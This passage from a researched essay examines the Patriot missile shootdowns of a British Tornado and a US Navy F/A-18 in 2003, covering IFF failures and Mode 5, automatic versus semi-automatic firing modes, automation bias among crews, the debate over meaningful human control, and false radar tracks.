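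| Other objects in the sky | None | Simplification; leaves out civil and enemy aircraft |

Before the query, the odds of missile to friend are 9 to 41,000, or about 1:4,556. The likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 5%, which is 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives about 1:228.

Five percent of the 41,000 friendly flights, or 2,050, do not answer, along with nine missiles. A missing answer makes the odds that a track is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft 20 times higher, but the track is still almost certainly friendly. A crew that fired at every track that did not answer would shoot at about 228 friendly aircraft for each missile.

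Changing the invented 5% failure rate changes the odds but does not reverse the conclusion. If only 1% of friendly aircraft failed to reply, the odds that a silent target was a missile rather than a friend would be about 1:46. If 20% failed, they would be about 1:911. Silence alone would make a missile at least as likely as a friend only if no more than about one friendly aircraft in 4,556 failed to reply. Given the Defense Science Board's assessment of Mode 4, it is hard to believe that the system was nearly that reliable.

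The Office of Technology Assessment had reached the same view in 1993 without the calculation. It wrote that where the United States had overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random would probably be friendly, so a failure to answer IFF would probably not justify firing.

The calculation leaves out the crew's most important evidence, the flight profile. To bring odds of 1:228 up to even, the profile would have to be 228 times as likely to come from a missile as from a silent friendly aircraft. In the invented figures used earlier, the wide classification rule fits 99% of missiles and 5% of friendly flights, a likelihood ratio of about 20, which leaves the odds at roughly 1:12. The tight rule fits 90% of missiles and one friendly flight in 2,000, a ratio of 1,800, which brings the odds to about 8:1 in favour of a missile. So a missing reply can reasonably add to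 a case for firing if the flight profile is distinctive, but the criteria in the Tornado's case were very broad.

These steps also assume that the profile and the missing reply are separate pieces of evidence. A crew that started from the missile symbol, which already reflected the missing reply, would count the factor of 20 twice.

The starting odds are also rough. They are based on the number of ballistic missiles, and would be even lower if based on the number of anti-radiation missiles, the type the Tornado appeared to be. But missiles tend to arrive in bursts, so a battery with fresh warning of an attack should start from higher odds than a monthly average. No one on 22 March could have known the final totals, but planners could have foreseen that friendly flights would greatly outnumber Iraqi missiles.

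A crew also cannot decide whether to fire from the odds alone, because shooting down a friendly aircraft and failing to stop a missile do different harm. But the lower the odds that the target is a missile, the stronger the case for finding another way to check.

### Corridors, routes and checks

Operators can use position to identify an aircraft whose transponder has failed. The Office of Technology Assessment described the usual arrangement, in which missile batteries had a strip of airspace that friendly aircraft crossed only through undefended corridors. An enemy could find the corridors by watching the traffic, so planners had to move them often. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors in addition to repairing Mode 4.

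Corridors would have offered more protection in Iraq than in the European war Patriot was designed for. No Iraqi aircraft flew, so there was little danger of one following coalition jets home, and planners could have left them in place for longer. The board of inquiry's criticism of the Tornado's route also supports this view.

Corridors work only if pilots stay inside them and every battery has the current map, which is hard to get to a crew without a data link. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft violated the Army's air defence areas many times. No Patriot shot one down, because the batteries were under a standing order to hold fire against aircraft. A similar order would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the crew's display showed it as a missile.

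Radar can also provide evidence that needs no cooperation from the aircraft. The spinning compressor or fan blades of a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the echo, and a sufficiently sophisticated radar can detect the pattern. A rocket-powered missile has no such blades. But the method depends heavily on the angle between the radar and the aircraft. In 1993, Patriot had no means of its own to positively identify an aircraft as hostile and relied on higher headquarters for that. The Tornado battery's connections to higher headquarters were its weakest.

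British repairs focused on alerting aircrews to a failed transponder. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's findings, recommended that every aircraft exchange a query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also recommended modifying the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure would trigger the cockpit warning. The ministry reported in May 2004 that this work was under way. The Cove dates a change in the pre-take-off checks to 2003.

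A check after take-off would catch a transponder that had failed on the runway, but not one that failed an hour later over Iraq. The cockpit warning would cover the rest of the flight. Either measure could have given Main and Williams a chance to use the failed-IFF procedure, if someone had also corrected the misleading instructions.

The wider British effort was slower. The National Audit Office examined the ministry's work on combat identification after the 2003 deaths. It found new equipment, training and better data on friendly fire, but called progress in speeding up the effort "mixed".

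### What Mode 5 changes

Mode 5 is the encrypted successor to Mode 4. It grew out of a 1995 requirement from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Armada International, and NATO's members agreed in 2002 to adopt it. Like Mode 4, it works by query and reply on the same two frequencies, but aircraft need a new transponder or interrogator and a new cryptographic computer.

Several changes in Mode 5 address known faults in Mode 4. Aviation Today (2019) reported that Mode 5 uses a secure code over longer ranges and no longer relies on a code that changes only once a day. When the code changes more often, a recorded signal becomes useless to an enemy sooner. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), adds that transponders wait a random interval before answering, so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap.

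The change most relevant to friendly fire is a query called lethal interrogation, which a battery or aircraft sends just before firing. A Mode 5 transponder should answer it even in standby. Pilots who deliberately stopped transmitting were a serious problem with the older system, and Asia Times describes the query as a way to get a reply from an aircraft that is flying radio silent. But a transponder in standby still has power. If the board was right about the Tornado's power supply, its transponder probably would not have answered a lethal interrogation either.

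Patriot was slow to benefit from Mode 5. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* gives 2006 as the planned date for a first operational test of Patriot's new interrogator. The following year's DOT&E report warned that the services were introducing Mode 5 without coordinating with one another, leaving a "great risk" that it would not prevent fratricide. In a joint exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013, US and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties to test the equipment. Many of the sets worked together, but the testers found deficiencies in Patriot and in the Navy's Aegis system, and concluded that both needed to make better use of lethal interrogation. Later Patriot software was meant to improve its Mode 5 interrogator.

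The exercise also showed that some command systems identified aircraft by Mode 5 but could not pass the result directly over Link 16, the military data network, because they used different versions of the message standard. A better transponder cannot solve this problem. A similar gap between systems kept Patriot from identifying the Navy F/A-18s in 2003.

Mode 5 also depends on people loading the right keys. *PMA-213 Crypto Modernization office receives kudos from NSA*, an announcement from the US Navy's NAVAIR, describes a stop-gap training programme set up because the Navy's existing instruction did not cover all the steps. Better encryption does not help a battery that never receives its codes, which is what happened with the Mode 1 codes in Kuwait.

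The US National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020. Leonardo (2016), the company leading the British work, announced that Britain planned to convert more than 400 aircraft, ships and ground systems by that year. *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire*, from the British defence procurement agency DE&S, puts the cost at £260 million across 31 types of equipment. Some American work ran past the deadline; Military & Aerospace Electronics gave 2021 as the planned release date for the F-22's new transponder.

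By 2026, Mode 5 had been the required standard for six years, though public reports do not show what share of all allied equipment could use it reliably. Manufacturers were still supplying and replacing sets. A contract for US Navy and Canadian aircraft was due to run until December 2025. D'Urso (2026) reports in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* that, in October 2026, a new combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16 had passed certification as a separate unit but still had to be tested aboard the aircraft. Some F-16s already had Mode 5 and had taken part successfully in the 2013 exercise.

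Friendly-fire losses have continued since the deadline. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with IFF faults of its own, shot down a Navy F/A-18. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). In its preliminary statement, Central Command did not say whether the F-16's IFF had been working or whether the other aircraft had queried it.

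## Automatic firing and what the crew could decide

A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode holds its fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while one in automatic mode fires at a qualifying threat unless an operator stops it.

| What the operator does | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the shot | Fires | Fires, though it needs no approval |
| Nothing | Holds fire | Fires |
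| Objects in time | Holds fire | Holds fire |

The choice of mode matters most when an operator is distracted, unsure, absent or too slow. Specialists call the operator "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. In both modes, the computer classifies the track before anyone decides whether to fire.

Some published descriptions blur the distinction between automatic and semi-automatic mode. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how people operate air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) quote a description of automatic mode in which "only the final launch decision" needs a human, but that is how semi-automatic mode works. They then explain that a battery in automatic mode can fire without further human action once it is ready.

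### A firing mode from a nuclear defence system

Hawley thought Patriot in semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before it. Automatic mode was a much bigger change, and he asked an engineer at the prime contractor where its engagement logic had come from. The engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account relies on Hawley's memory of one conversation, but he was working on Patriot's development at the time.

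Once someone gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There would have been few friendly objects at that height, and a wasted interceptor would have mattered little compared with a nuclear warhead that got through.

Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where tracks are harder to tell apart and a mistaken shot can kill an aircrew. Hawley writes that operators also had few "decision leverage points" in automatic mode, or places where they could influence the logic while it was running. An operator who doubted the computer's conclusion could do little except stop the engagement.

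When Patriot entered service, the Army told units not to use its automatic mode. Some officers had wanted it to be the normal way of using the system, but early studies that Hawley worked on found it unsuitable against aircraft. The mode stayed in the software because it was already available and might have helped in some Cold War attacks. In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter to the editor of Armed Forces Journal, Hawley says the official position against using it lasted until the 1991 Gulf War.

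That position changed when Patriot began to be used against ballistic missiles. These engagements are too fast and complex for an operator to take part in every step, so in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Afterward the Army was confident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft and a 1992 warning from Hawley.

### Which mode the batteries were in

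In the Ministry of Defence's report on the Tornado, "autonomous" means that the battery was isolated from headquarters, so the word does not rule out semi-automatic mode.

The same report supports the view that a person had to approve the shot. It states that the crew "launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons who wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 essay, also describes the battery as semi-automatic, with a human approving each engagement.

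Other accounts suggest that the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley's letter in Armed Forces Journal attributes both shootdowns to a system "used in automatic mode". His 2017 essay adds that after the Tornado was lost, batteries put their launchers on standby so that they could stay in automatic mode without firing, which suggests that automatic mode was already common. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". MIT Technology Review reported that the 40 American batteries were set to a high degree of automation, but it was summarising the board's findings, so its report is not separate evidence.

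These accounts may be compatible. Hawley says the batteries in the F/A-18 shootdown were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a crew could turn on automatic firing for one type of threat. A battery set up this way might fire at a ballistic missile by itself but wait for approval before engaging an anti-radiation missile. The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado were watching for ballistic missiles, so they may have been using such a setting, though no public source confirms it. The evidence that a person fired at the Tornado is stronger than the evidence that the battery fired by itself. The British board had statements from American witnesses, while Hawley's letter covers two different incidents in one phrase.

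There is much less doubt about the F/A-18. Hawley and CNA agree that the Patriot engaged it automatically after the battalion command post ordered the launchers made ready.

The F-16 incident is harder to explain because the battery did not fire even though its crew had reportedly left it on automatic. The launchers may have been on standby, which was becoming common after the Tornado shootdown, or the automatic setting may have covered only ballistic missiles.

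### Trained to react and to trust

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training. The British board criticised that training for teaching them to recognise generic threats without concentrating on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. They were ready to respond to a missile symbol but had little practice in recognising a false one.

The board wrote that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley's 2007 report describes the culture in almost the same words, "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", so the two descriptions may share a source in the parallel British and American inquiries. The Defense Science Board also found that operators were trained to trust the software.

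According to Hawley, units practised air battles much as they practised packing up and setting up their equipment, by repeating a routine until they mastered it. Their evaluations tested the same routines, so a crew could pass them all and reasonably believe it was ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and said that crews "trained to such a limited standard" should not be in charge of so lethal a system. The British and American boards therefore agree more than they seem to, since the crew had met the Army's standard but that standard was too low.

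Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army reduced both the training of Patriot operators and the experience level of its crews, though he does not say by how much. It tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the battery's control station and the battalion command post. Bode and Watts, citing Scharre's book *Army of None*, report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision to fire on the Tornado. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley argues that becoming merely competent at such a job takes several years of full-time work, and that the Army's personnel system usually moved people on before then.

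Crews also believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Operational tests had shown that it could, but Hawley found that the Army had let crews go on believing otherwise. An operator with that belief would accept a missile symbol as correct and have only to decide how fast to shoot.

### The vigilance study

General Vane's 2004 request to the Army Research Laboratory began with an email asking how to "establish vigilance at the proper time". He described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators were not alert, did not take in what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

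Hawley's team used established methods for case studies and for investigating human error, and described a chain of causes. It starts with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without enough thought for the people who will use them. Operators must then do whatever the machine cannot. The team found that Patriot's designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how they would affect the combined reliability of the machine and crew.

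Later links in the chain are the Army's failure to deal with known classification errors, its faith in technology, the drill-based training and the inexperienced crews. The last link is the operators' misuse of the automation, which they relied on too heavily. The team was careful not to blame the operators too much, because designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had years earlier made the decisions that led to this point.

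The team recommended that the Army re-examine Patriot's automation so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. It also recommended developing more expert crews. It chose the word "expertise" over "training" because it wanted operators who could think critically about an unfamiliar situation, which more of the same drills would not teach them to do.

The study explains how the two shootdowns could have happened, but it cannot measure how much each cause contributed. Hawley's report describes no comparison between the crews that fired and crews that saw a doubtful track and held their fire. Vane had also assumed part of the answer by asking how the air defence branch got into a situation where the shootdowns were "almost inevitable", as Hawley puts it.

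A lack of "vigilance" also fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were paying attention but did not doubt what they saw, and a more alert crew with the same training might have fired sooner. In the F/A-18 case, CNA found that the Patriot operator had not been monitoring the available information, which included reports that the aircraft was friendly.

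### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Hawley attributes both kinds of failure to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. A biased operator may stop checking for problems, or may check and still follow the system's recommendation.

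Operators can reasonably come to trust the machine through experience. If, for illustration, one in 100 missile symbols were wrong and the errors were independent, an operator who had seen 50 symbols would have about a 60 percent chance of never having seen a mistake (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). If every missile symbol in a training exercise stands for a simulated missile, the operator will see no errors in that exercise. In Iraq, friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles, so a much larger share of the symbols could have been wrong, and operators would not have known this from their earlier experience.

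Boredom makes checking harder. Staying alert for hours when nothing happens is tiring, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to do it. Operators who only monitor a system also lose track of the wider situation, such as which aircraft are in the area and where they are going. When an alarm comes, they have to work this out again before they can judge the alarm, which is what Vane meant by the minute of panic.

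Long periods of monitoring also weaken the skills an operator needs in an emergency. Bode and Watts take this point from the vigilance project's first technical report, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). An operator who has nothing reasonable to do while the system works normally is unlikely to be much use as a backup when it fails.

Trusting the system too little can be just as deadly. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending. Relying more on the system might have saved the aircraft. Operators have to know when to believe the display and when to question it, which is much harder than always doing one or the other.

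How an organisation uses a machine affects how much its operators trust it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Kahn and colleagues work, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that training, doctrine and certification can build automation bias into how a system is used, and that accidents can still happen even when efforts to reduce the bias succeed.

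### Was a person really deciding?

Hawley wrote in 2017 that an automated system "in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect fully automated. In *Not by widgets alone*, he had said only that poor training and extensive automation "can result in" such a system. The stronger 2017 claim implies that a crew would approve a wrong classification as readily as a right one, so its approval would add no protection. Counting how often crews refused to fire at tracks that Patriot had wrongly labelled as missiles would test this, but no public source gives that number.

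The Tornado shootdown fits the claim well. The crew's only known check was the IFF query, which was not independent of the symbol. A battery set to fire automatically at anti-radiation missiles would probably have shot the Tornado down too.

How far this counts against the crew depends partly on how much time they had. Hawley's 2007 report gives the decision time as less than ten seconds, while the British board gives about one minute. A crew could do little in ten seconds except accept or reject the symbol, but in a minute they might have watched the track until the computer reclassified it. One figure may be the time the crew had and the other the time they took. If both measure the same thing, the board's is more reliable, because it comes from a formal investigation of this one event, while Hawley mentions his in passing and gives no source.

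Evidence from other batteries counts against the strong version of the claim. Bode and Watts quote Riggs, a reporter embedded with Patriot units during the war. He said the computers created false targets and sometimes identified American aircraft as ballistic missiles, which left operators wondering whether what they saw was real. Operators who wondered this were not accepting every symbol. All but two of the American engagements were against real missiles, so most of the false targets Riggs described cannot have led to a launch.

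Crews may not deserve all the credit for this, because some launchers were on standby after the Tornado shootdown and the computer may have dropped or reclassified some tracks before anyone had to decide. But Riggs's account makes it unlikely that Patriot crews always followed the computer's recommendations.

A semi-automatic battery cannot fire unless someone acts, so even a badly trained operator can prevent a launch by doing nothing. An automatic battery can fire even when the whole crew has taken cover, because nobody is there to stop it. Hawley complains that a "warm body" at the console could meet the Army's requirement for "positive human control". Such an operator is a poor safeguard, but still better than none in semi-automatic mode.

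The claim also depends on what counts as adequate training. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequate training" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system. If no amount of training is enough, the claim applies to every crew, and the problem is the supervisory job itself.

### When there is no time to ask

The argument for automatic firing is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. If a battery has two minutes to respond to a salvo of 20 missiles, a crew that needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve 12, leaving eight missiles unanswered. If each decision takes a full minute, which is what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had, the crew can approve only two. The salvo size and the two-minute limit are invented, but Bertuccelli's slides give a range of ten seconds to a minute for checking and identifying a target.

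Hawley accepts this argument despite his criticism of Patriot. He writes that operators who control the system too tightly during a mass attack could be overwhelmed, and he regards such tight control as the opposite error to trusting the system too much. Some weapons leave operators even less time. Bode and Watts found that many of the short-range air defence systems they studied can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds.

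Requiring approval from higher up takes even longer. Hawley thinks the Air Force's restriction after the F/A-18 shootdown effectively took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. The restriction did the coalition no harm because no more Iraqi missiles came.

Automatic mode was meant for large salvos, but Iraq fired ballistic missiles so rarely that on most days crews could have considered each one separately. Commanders could not have known this in advance, and they had reason to fear missiles with chemical warheads. As the war went on, though, they could have reserved automatic firing for large salvos and required approval to fire at anything that might be an aircraft. This would have helped with a track like the Tornado's only if the crew had also known how to question it. It would not have protected the F/A-18 if automatic firing at ballistic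 missiles had stayed on, because Patriot mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

The Patriot shootdowns have become a standard example in the international debate on autonomous weapons. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many participants want a rule that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they disagree about what this requires.

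Larry Lewis, who wrote CNA's 2018 paper and had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot, thinks the debate is too focused on the moment of firing. People also make bad decisions at that moment. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the 2003 fighting in Iraq, and mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In many of these cases, a person had looked at the target and chosen to shoot.

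Lewis argues that control should cover the whole process that leads to an attack. For the F/A-18 he lists earlier points at which people could have reduced the risk:

- Planners chose to put Patriot batteries in the Karbala area.
- They did not set up corridors for returning aircraft.
- The crew of the radar aircraft did not work towards a shared picture with the Patriot units.
- Training and doctrine did not encourage Patriot operators to compare their tracks with other information.
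- The Patriot units did not tell higher headquarters, which might have known more, that they were about to engage.

His evidence that earlier control works comes from Afghanistan, where commanders began moving some of the hardest judgments into the planning stage in 2009. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Although a ground operation planned over days is very different from a missile engagement that lasts a minute, the lesson may apply even more strongly to Patriot, because having less time to decide makes earlier decisions matter more.

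Bode and Watts give more weight to the operator. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several cases in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations, because operators have a job that looks small but is too complex to do in the time allowed. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the machine's decisions.

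Their evidence consists only of case studies of failures, which cannot show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes. They also write, incorrectly, that Patriot's targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set". Engineers wrote its classification rules, so it did not learn them from examples. This error does not affect their argument about the crews, who would have faced the same symbol and the same deadline either way.

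Bode and Watts cite a 1987 US law that forbids lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", and they treat it as covering Patriot. They point out that nobody has defined an affirmative human decision. It could mean approving each shot or turning on automatic mode at the start of a shift.

*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, calls it a design failure to give a person no task except approving what a machine does. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, raises the possibility that adding people to systems that work at machine speed might make those systems worse. Both give reasons to doubt that a person can do the job as it stands, which could justify either slowing the machine down or removing the person. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy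 report from ARI, lists Patriot among the weapons that can fire without a person pulling the trigger each time. It proposes certifying such systems before the military buys them, so that commanders know under what conditions the systems are likely to fail.

In the Tornado case, Lewis's approach and that of Bode and Watts lead to similar conclusions. The crew met none of Bode and Watts's conditions. They had not learned that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, they had no live picture of friendly flights, and the Army had trained them to trust the display. Other people had made the decisions behind each of these gaps before the Tornado took off. When the symbol appeared, the crew could still have held their fire, but little of what they knew gave them a reason to.

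## False missile tracks and the F/A-18 shootdown

A Patriot display can show a missile where there is none for two reasons. The computer may have mislabelled a real aircraft, as it did with the Tornado, or it may have opened a track for an object that does not exist. Robert Riggs, the reporter who travelled with Patriot units in 2003, described both errors in *The Patriot Flawed?*, a CBS News *60 Minutes* report.

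These errors need different remedies. A tighter classification rule or checking the track data could catch a mislabelled jet, because it still has a jet's speed and height. But a false track may have a missile's speed, height and direction, and would then pass even a strict rule.

The public accounts differ on which error killed Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's published findings describe a real aircraft that was mislabeled, while Hawley, who had seen classified findings, describes a false track.

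### Central Command's account

Patriot missiles hit White's F/A-18C shortly after midnight, Iraqi time. Aviation Safety Network's user-compiled entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives the time as 00:45 on 3 April, which was still 2 April in GMT.

According to The Washington Post's report on Central Command's summary, one Patriot battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile, and its crew concluded that it was heading for them and the unit they were protecting. With their reports in agreement, operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

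The Post wrote that the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors launched. The summary adds that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but doesn't specify the procedures or who broke them.

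An order to go to launch status is not necessarily an order to fire. The Post's paraphrase omits this distinction, which is central to Hawley's account. But according to the summary, the command post's staff also "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they did mean to shoot.

All of this describes a real aircraft that was misidentified. Central Command's first statement, in April 2003, also described the shootdown this way, saying that the Patriot battery had locked on to the Hornet, as CBS News reported at the time.

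### The order to make the launchers ready

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. This put a human decision back into the process, but the effect of that decision depended on the system's mode, which was set elsewhere.

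| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an officer can order launchers to ready as a precaution, but in automatic mode the same order causes the battery to fire if a missile track is already on the display. A battery behaved the same way in both modes while its launchers were on standby, so its behavior would not have reminded an officer which mode it was in. A panel at the command post showed the state of each battery, but the public descriptions do not say whether this included the firing mode.

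On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

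Riggs (2004) broadcast a similar story, *Blue On Blue*, on a Dallas television station ten months before Central Command released its summary. Riggs's sources said that an officer at the command post told Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, to bring its launchers "up to operate", and that this started a sequence leading to the automatic launch of two missiles. Riggs relied on unnamed Army sources and Hawley on the inquiry, but both accounts may come from the same soldiers. Given these accounts and the summary's reference to "launch status", it is fairly safe to conclude that the fatal order changed the state of the launchers.

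The officer's intent is less certain. Riggs also reports that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, held its fire on a second missile track "despite orders to launch". If the command post gave those orders, its staff were willing to shoot at the second track and may have been willing to shoot at the first.

Riggs gives the fullest public description of what the crews saw. Their radars clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area. Echo's display then showed a ballistic missile symbol that looked highly credible and did not resemble the false tracks the crew had seen before. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it included a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo's position. The command post's display also showed the missile, and a second target marked unknown. Riggs's sources mention further corroboration of a launch but do not say what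 it was.

A crew member could have pressed a tab for "track amplification data", which would have shown whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed. The Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked.

White saw the launches as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He radioed the other pilot and turned, and the missiles turned after him. His father, Dennis, gave this account in interviews after hearing it from Navy officials. NBC News reported that he said it was over in less than ten seconds, while CBS News reported that he said it was probably over within four. The display in Echo's control station showed the supposed incoming missile as destroyed, and the crews were euphoric.

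The other F/A-18 was still flying south. On Alpha Battery's display it suddenly changed from an unknown target to another ballistic missile. Alpha's officers were farther back and had more time, so they waited and examined the flight data. The aircraft returned safely to the carrier.

According to CBS News, Riggs was reporting from the battery that an American F-16 hit in March. Riggs had crossed into Iraq with Echo, so the crew that fired on White may have been attacked by a friendly aircraft nine days earlier. If so, they were using a repaired or replacement radar. No official source confirms this.

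### Hundreds of false tracks

Patriot crews in Kuwait had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion. Soldiers and commanders told Riggs they had never seen anything like them before operating in Kuwait. Before the invasion, at a command post in Camp Virginia, Riggs watched soldiers focus on the symbol of an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's maker, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

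A battle captain wrote daily reports about the problem and said they went to higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. After a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier in the control station told the reporters he had wondered at first whether the missile was real.

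The estimate of "hundreds" comes from Riggs's later reporting, quoted in the Military.com article *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*. The estimate covers the period before and during the invasion. Crews often had only unreliable mobile phones for asking other batteries whether a target was real.

The same article quotes an air battle log entry from about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost. A battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired "before they could override". Space Command, whose satellites could look for a real launch, confirmed that the track was spurious. If the log is accurate, a false track had already caused an automatic launch before either aircraft was hit, and the usual count of 11 Patriot engagements omits at least one launch at a false track. The entry would also be evidence against the claim that crews could always handle false tracks.

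Riggs's sources got some details wrong. *Blue On Blue* says in one passage that the Tornado appeared on the radar display as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile, but the British inquiry found that it appeared as an anti-radiation missile. Army documents do confirm, however, that false tracks occurred well beyond one battalion. An internal report, which the Army briefly posted online by mistake, described false missile tracks at a battery in Jordan before the invasion. Nobody passed this information to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, although doing so could have reduced the problem, according to the report. A September 2003 information paper from the U.S. Army's air defence school also lists the failure to share "anomalies" among sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan.

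Patriot had also shown false tracks in the 1991 Gulf War. *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Department of Defense history of that war, refers to a "flurry" of them early in the conflict.

The cause in 2003 remains uncertain. The Army command in charge of Patriot in the theatre blamed part of its troubles on "cluttered cyberspace", according to Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. So much electronic equipment was operating at once that signals interfered with one another and confused radars and communications. The command wrote that this could have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown and recommended studying the problem, with Korea in mind. No other published Army document comes as close to Hawley's account.

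According to the same document, Patriot radars malfunctioned regularly in the desert until two days before the invasion, when Raytheon's engineers got them working properly. Some of the false tracks that Riggs saw in Kuwait may instead have come from faulty equipment. That cannot explain all the false tracks, because Riggs's sources say they continued through the war and appeared again months later in exercises at Fort Bliss, Texas. Several Patriot radars might also operate close together at Fort Bliss, so the false tracks reported there are consistent with interference, but they are equally consistent with a software fault.

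In early 2004 Raytheon referred Riggs's questions to the Army, whose spokesmen said that commanders could not discuss the matter until the investigations were over. Both Raytheon and the Army declined to appear on 60 Minutes. After the investigations, in David Talbot's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), Raytheon spokesman Guy Shields said that identification and shared awareness were problems that went beyond Patriot, and that only the Army could talk about what it had done. The Army told the magazine that it was making repairs. Neither Raytheon nor the Army denied or explained the false tracks in these replies.

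### How one radar could create a ghost for another

Theodore Postol, the physicist who had challenged the Army's claims about Patriot in 1991, proposed that Patriot radars were picking up echoes of one another's pulses. He presented this idea in a short set of slides, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*.

A radar finds the distance to an object by timing the echo of its pulse. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, so the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. Suppose two radars of the same type, A and B, are illuminating the same jet in the same operating mode. A pulse from B bounces off the jet and reaches A. If A's computer processes it as a late echo of A's own pulse, it will place a second object on the same line of sight as the jet but farther away. Some jammers create false objects this way deliberately, by sending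 a radar's pulse back to it after a short delay.

The ghost's distance beyond the jet is

extra distance = (speed of light × Δt + ΔR) ÷ 2

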